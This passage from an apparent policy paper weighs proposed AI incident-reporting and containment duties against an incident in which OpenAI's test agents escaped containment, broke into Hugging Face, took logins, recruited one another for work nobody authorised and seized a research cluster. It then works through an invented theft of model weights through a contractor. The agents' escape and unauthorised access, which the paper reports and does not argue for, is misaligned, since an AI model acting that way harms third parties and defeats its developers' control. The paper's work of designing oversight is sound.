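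### Whether a duty about weights would have applied

OpenAI easily meets the $1 billion spending test suggested earlier. The law would cover Hugging Face only as a custodian, if a covered developer stored unpublished weights there. It is harder to determine whether a security compromise occurred under the definition adapted from telecoms law.

The break-in itself doesn't fit that definition because the agents took credentials, private code and a few datasets related to the test, but not protected weights. To apply the definition, a regulator would have had to find a compromise inside OpenAI's own systems.

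It could have argued that the barrier between the agents and the internet also protected the weights, so the barrier's failure was a compromise. That would be true only if the weights sat behind the same barrier. Under this argument, two developers whose agents did identical damage could have different legal duties because they had arranged their networks differently.

The definition also covers unauthorised use of an unreleased model. This could include what happened when agents running OpenAI's research prototype recruited one another for work that nobody had authorised. OpenAI could reply that it had authorised the test, and that an agent's actions during a test are the model's behaviour, not somebody's use of it. This part of the definition would not cover the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already public.

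The regulator's best argument concerns 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained access tokens for a service that stores secrets. If those tokens could have unlocked weights, the event enabled unauthorised access and was clearly a compromise. But it happened six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The telecoms limb on connected compromises doesn't close the gap. The original limb would not cover Hugging Face, which is not a public network or service, and the adapted version covers only compromises of protected weights. The adapted version might have applied if Hugging Face had happened to store a developer's secret weights on the affected servers, so OpenAI's legal duty would have depended on what else Hugging Face kept there.

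To close the gap, Parliament would have to protect other people's computer systems as well as model weights. An example trigger is that an AI system the developer is training, testing or using internally "gains access to another person's computer system by using someone else's login or getting past a security control, without permission". This wording excludes customers' misuse of public chatbots and an agent's ordinary web browsing, and it doesn't require proof of deception.

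This duty should have its own part of the Act. It protects different people, and a minister making rules under it would regulate how developers contain their agents, which Parliament should debate openly. But the telecoms rules on warning and helping other companies would transfer well. On 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' exposed logins to create files on the platform. Under the illustrative trigger, OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face once it knew, which could have been 46 days before the break-in. It is less certain that anyone would have recognised the importance of such a report, since OpenAI's own leaders did not.

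### The response, the inquiry and the lawsuit

If the law had included this containment duty, with the same response times as for a model that gets past a control protecting weights, OpenAI would have had 30 minutes to stop similar runs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate knowing what to look for, so it may be optimistic, but a day is far longer than the 30 minutes allowed.

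California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected another agent's escape within minutes, but that the run continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is right, the delay would have breached the schedule's requirement to stop the run at once. The rule should therefore require an alert to stop the agent automatically, since a developer could otherwise claim to have complied by paging someone.

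OpenAI could have met most of the reporting deadlines suggested earlier. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, the full report would have been due on 23 July and the final one on 20 August, six days before OpenAI published its technical report. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

The independent inquiry was weaker than one a regulator could have conducted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May. Mission Local reports that the three investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those are the main things a regulator would need to know.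 METR, where two of the three work, has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A regulator could divide its own inquiry in the same way.

None of the emergency orders suggested earlier would have helped, because each depends on a threat to protected weights. A minister could have done the most good on 7 July by keeping the cyber tests stopped, but would have needed both a wider power and a report of the takeover two days before.

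Without a specific duty to enforce, California's attorney general turned to older laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. It also wants an injunction, which matters far more than penalties of that size. As with the FCC's use of its 1994 wiretap law, the two sides will have to argue about whether the older laws apply as well as whether the safeguards were good enough.

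Other states have also demanded information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the research prototype as a model that OpenAI "released", but OpenAI never released it. Officials who received proper incident reports would be less likely to make that mistake.

### An invented theft through a contractor

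Giant, the invented developer with $20 billion in turnover, has lent the weights of an unreleased model to Annex, an invented testing firm with eight staff. A group backed by a foreign state takes over an Annex engineer's laptop while she is logged in. Over six days, the group compresses the 2-terabyte weights file to 500 gigabytes and sends it out disguised as test results, 400 gigabytes through Annex's main connection and 100 through a backup service. The transfer finishes on a Friday afternoon, and an alarm sounds at Annex at 10 p.m. that night.

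The table applies the rules suggested in earlier sections, including a duty on custodians of any size.

| Time since the alarm | What the rules require | What Giant does not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (Friday, 10:30 p.m.) | Annex calls Giant, pauses work on the model, blocks outgoing data and saves its records | Whether the engineer is just working late |
| 2 hours (midnight) | Logs show 400 gigabytes of unexplained traffic. Giant must assume a theft and cut every known route within an hour | What the traffic contained, and whether the engineer is a spy or a victim |
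| 3 hours (Saturday, 1 a.m.) | Giant sends the regulator a short notice | The same |
| 26 hours (Saturday midnight) | Giant has locked down its other copies, changed keys and logins, disconnected Annex and sent the first warnings | Who has the data, and how much of the model it includes |
| 3 days (Monday, 10 p.m.) | Giant sends a full report. Investigators have found the compression program, so the thief may have four-fifths of the model | Whether there was another route |
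| 7 days | Giant has a plan for helping defenders. Investigators find the backup route and conclude that the copy is complete | Whether the group has used the model or passed it on |
| 1 month | Giant sends its final report | Possibly still how the group is using the model |

The theft ended about six hours before the alarm, so no response that night could have prevented it. Blocking outgoing data was still right, because nobody could have known at the time that the theft was over. The measures that reduce the harm in this case are the warnings and the help for defenders.

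Giant could easily mislead people unintentionally. On Saturday, 400 gigabytes looks like a fifth of a 2-terabyte file, which may be too little to run the model. If Giant tells the regulator that the thief has "at most 20%" of the file, the regulator may decide to delay the warnings. The form for the first notice should therefore ask for the developer's measurements and leave the developer's conclusions for later.

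The preventive rules would give the regulator a case against both companies. A single laptop was enough to obtain a readable copy of the weights, and the thief removed the copy undetected in six days, far short of the suggested 100. A good criminal gang could also take over a laptop, so the group's method would count against Giant even if, as it may argue, it only had to withstand criminals and not states. The regulator should also ask why Annex needed a copy of the weights at all.

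SB 53 would require much less. Its harm test means Giant would have no duty to report the theft during the month in the table. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* says that a large developer's framework must also cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. Read literally, that need not include a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. If Giant did eventually report, the law would protect the details reasonably well. According to CounselStack, such reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and officials must "strongly consider" cybersecurity risks before sharing them.

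### Where two duties conflict

On Friday night Annex must both stop the theft and save the evidence, including the contents of the server's memory. Copying 2 terabytes of memory at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, which is longer than the 30 minutes allowed. A thief who noticed the copying could send 100 gigabytes in 80 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection. Annex should therefore block the network first, leave the machine running and copy its memory afterwards. The thief may have left a program that deletes evidence when it loses contact, but that risk is reasonable when the alternative could be losing the rest of the weights.

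The schedule also requires Giant to secure or remove the weights at Annex. If Giant deletes them, investigators may lose the traces of how the thief read the file. The rule should let Giant instead encrypt the whole drive with a key that Annex doesn't have.

On Saturday an intelligence agency asks Giant to delay its warnings, because the agency is watching the computer that received the data. Giant's deadline for the first warnings is midnight. None of the suggested emergency orders lets a minister postpone a warning, so Giant must either break the regulations or refuse the agency. The Act needs an order that allows such a delay for a limited time, perhaps a week at most. A judge would have to approve it, in this case by Wednesday. The government should take over protecting the people who go unwarned, since it is making them bear the risk.

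Reporting can also take time away from containment, especially at a firm with eight staff. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the incident. The three-hour notice should fit into a short phone call.

### Drafting faults and how to correct them

The harm test in the state laws would not have required a report of Giant's theft, even though the theft was far more dangerous than many incidents that injure someone. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. For weights, the trigger could be "unauthorised access to protected weights, or to anything that would allow such access, whether or not anyone has suffered harm". That wording would have required a report on Friday night.

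Annex would fall outside the law if a drafter copied the exemption for micro-entities from the telecoms regulations. Only its contract would then bind it, and that might require it to inform Giant "promptly". If its staff waited until 9 a.m. on Monday, Giant would lose 59 hours. The Act should cover custodians of any size and require them to call the developer within 30 minutes of a serious alarm. If a firm this small cannot keep someone on duty at night, it can pay the developer or the cloud host to monitor its systems, or work without a copy.

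The schedule's label "confirmed exfiltration" requires more certainty than Giant had. On a strict reading, it would not have applied until Monday at the earliest, when investigators found the compression program, and the warnings would have gone out on Tuesday instead of Saturday. The trigger should be "reasonable grounds to suspect that all or part of the weights have left". Some warnings will then turn out to be wrong, so they should go confidentially to the most likely targets and state how sure the developer is.

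The condition for restarting similarly depends on knowing the thief's route, because outside testers must try that route and fail. Giant took a week to find the second route and might never have found it. A developer that can't establish the route should be able to restart once it has rebuilt the affected systems and testers have attacked them by every plausible route without success.

The remaining fault is treating the specified measures as the whole duty. Suppose Annex was also testing a model for Stealth, the invented company with no product. The schedule doesn't require Giant to warn Stealth, so Giant could complete every step on time while the group copied Stealth's weights from the same servers.

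The Act needs a clause that preserves the general duty, as in UK telecoms law, but companies may ignore that duty if the regulator asks only about the schedule. The regulator should therefore use the final report form to ask what other steps the developer considered and why it did or didn't take them, so that Giant, for example, would have to explain in writing why it never called Stealth.
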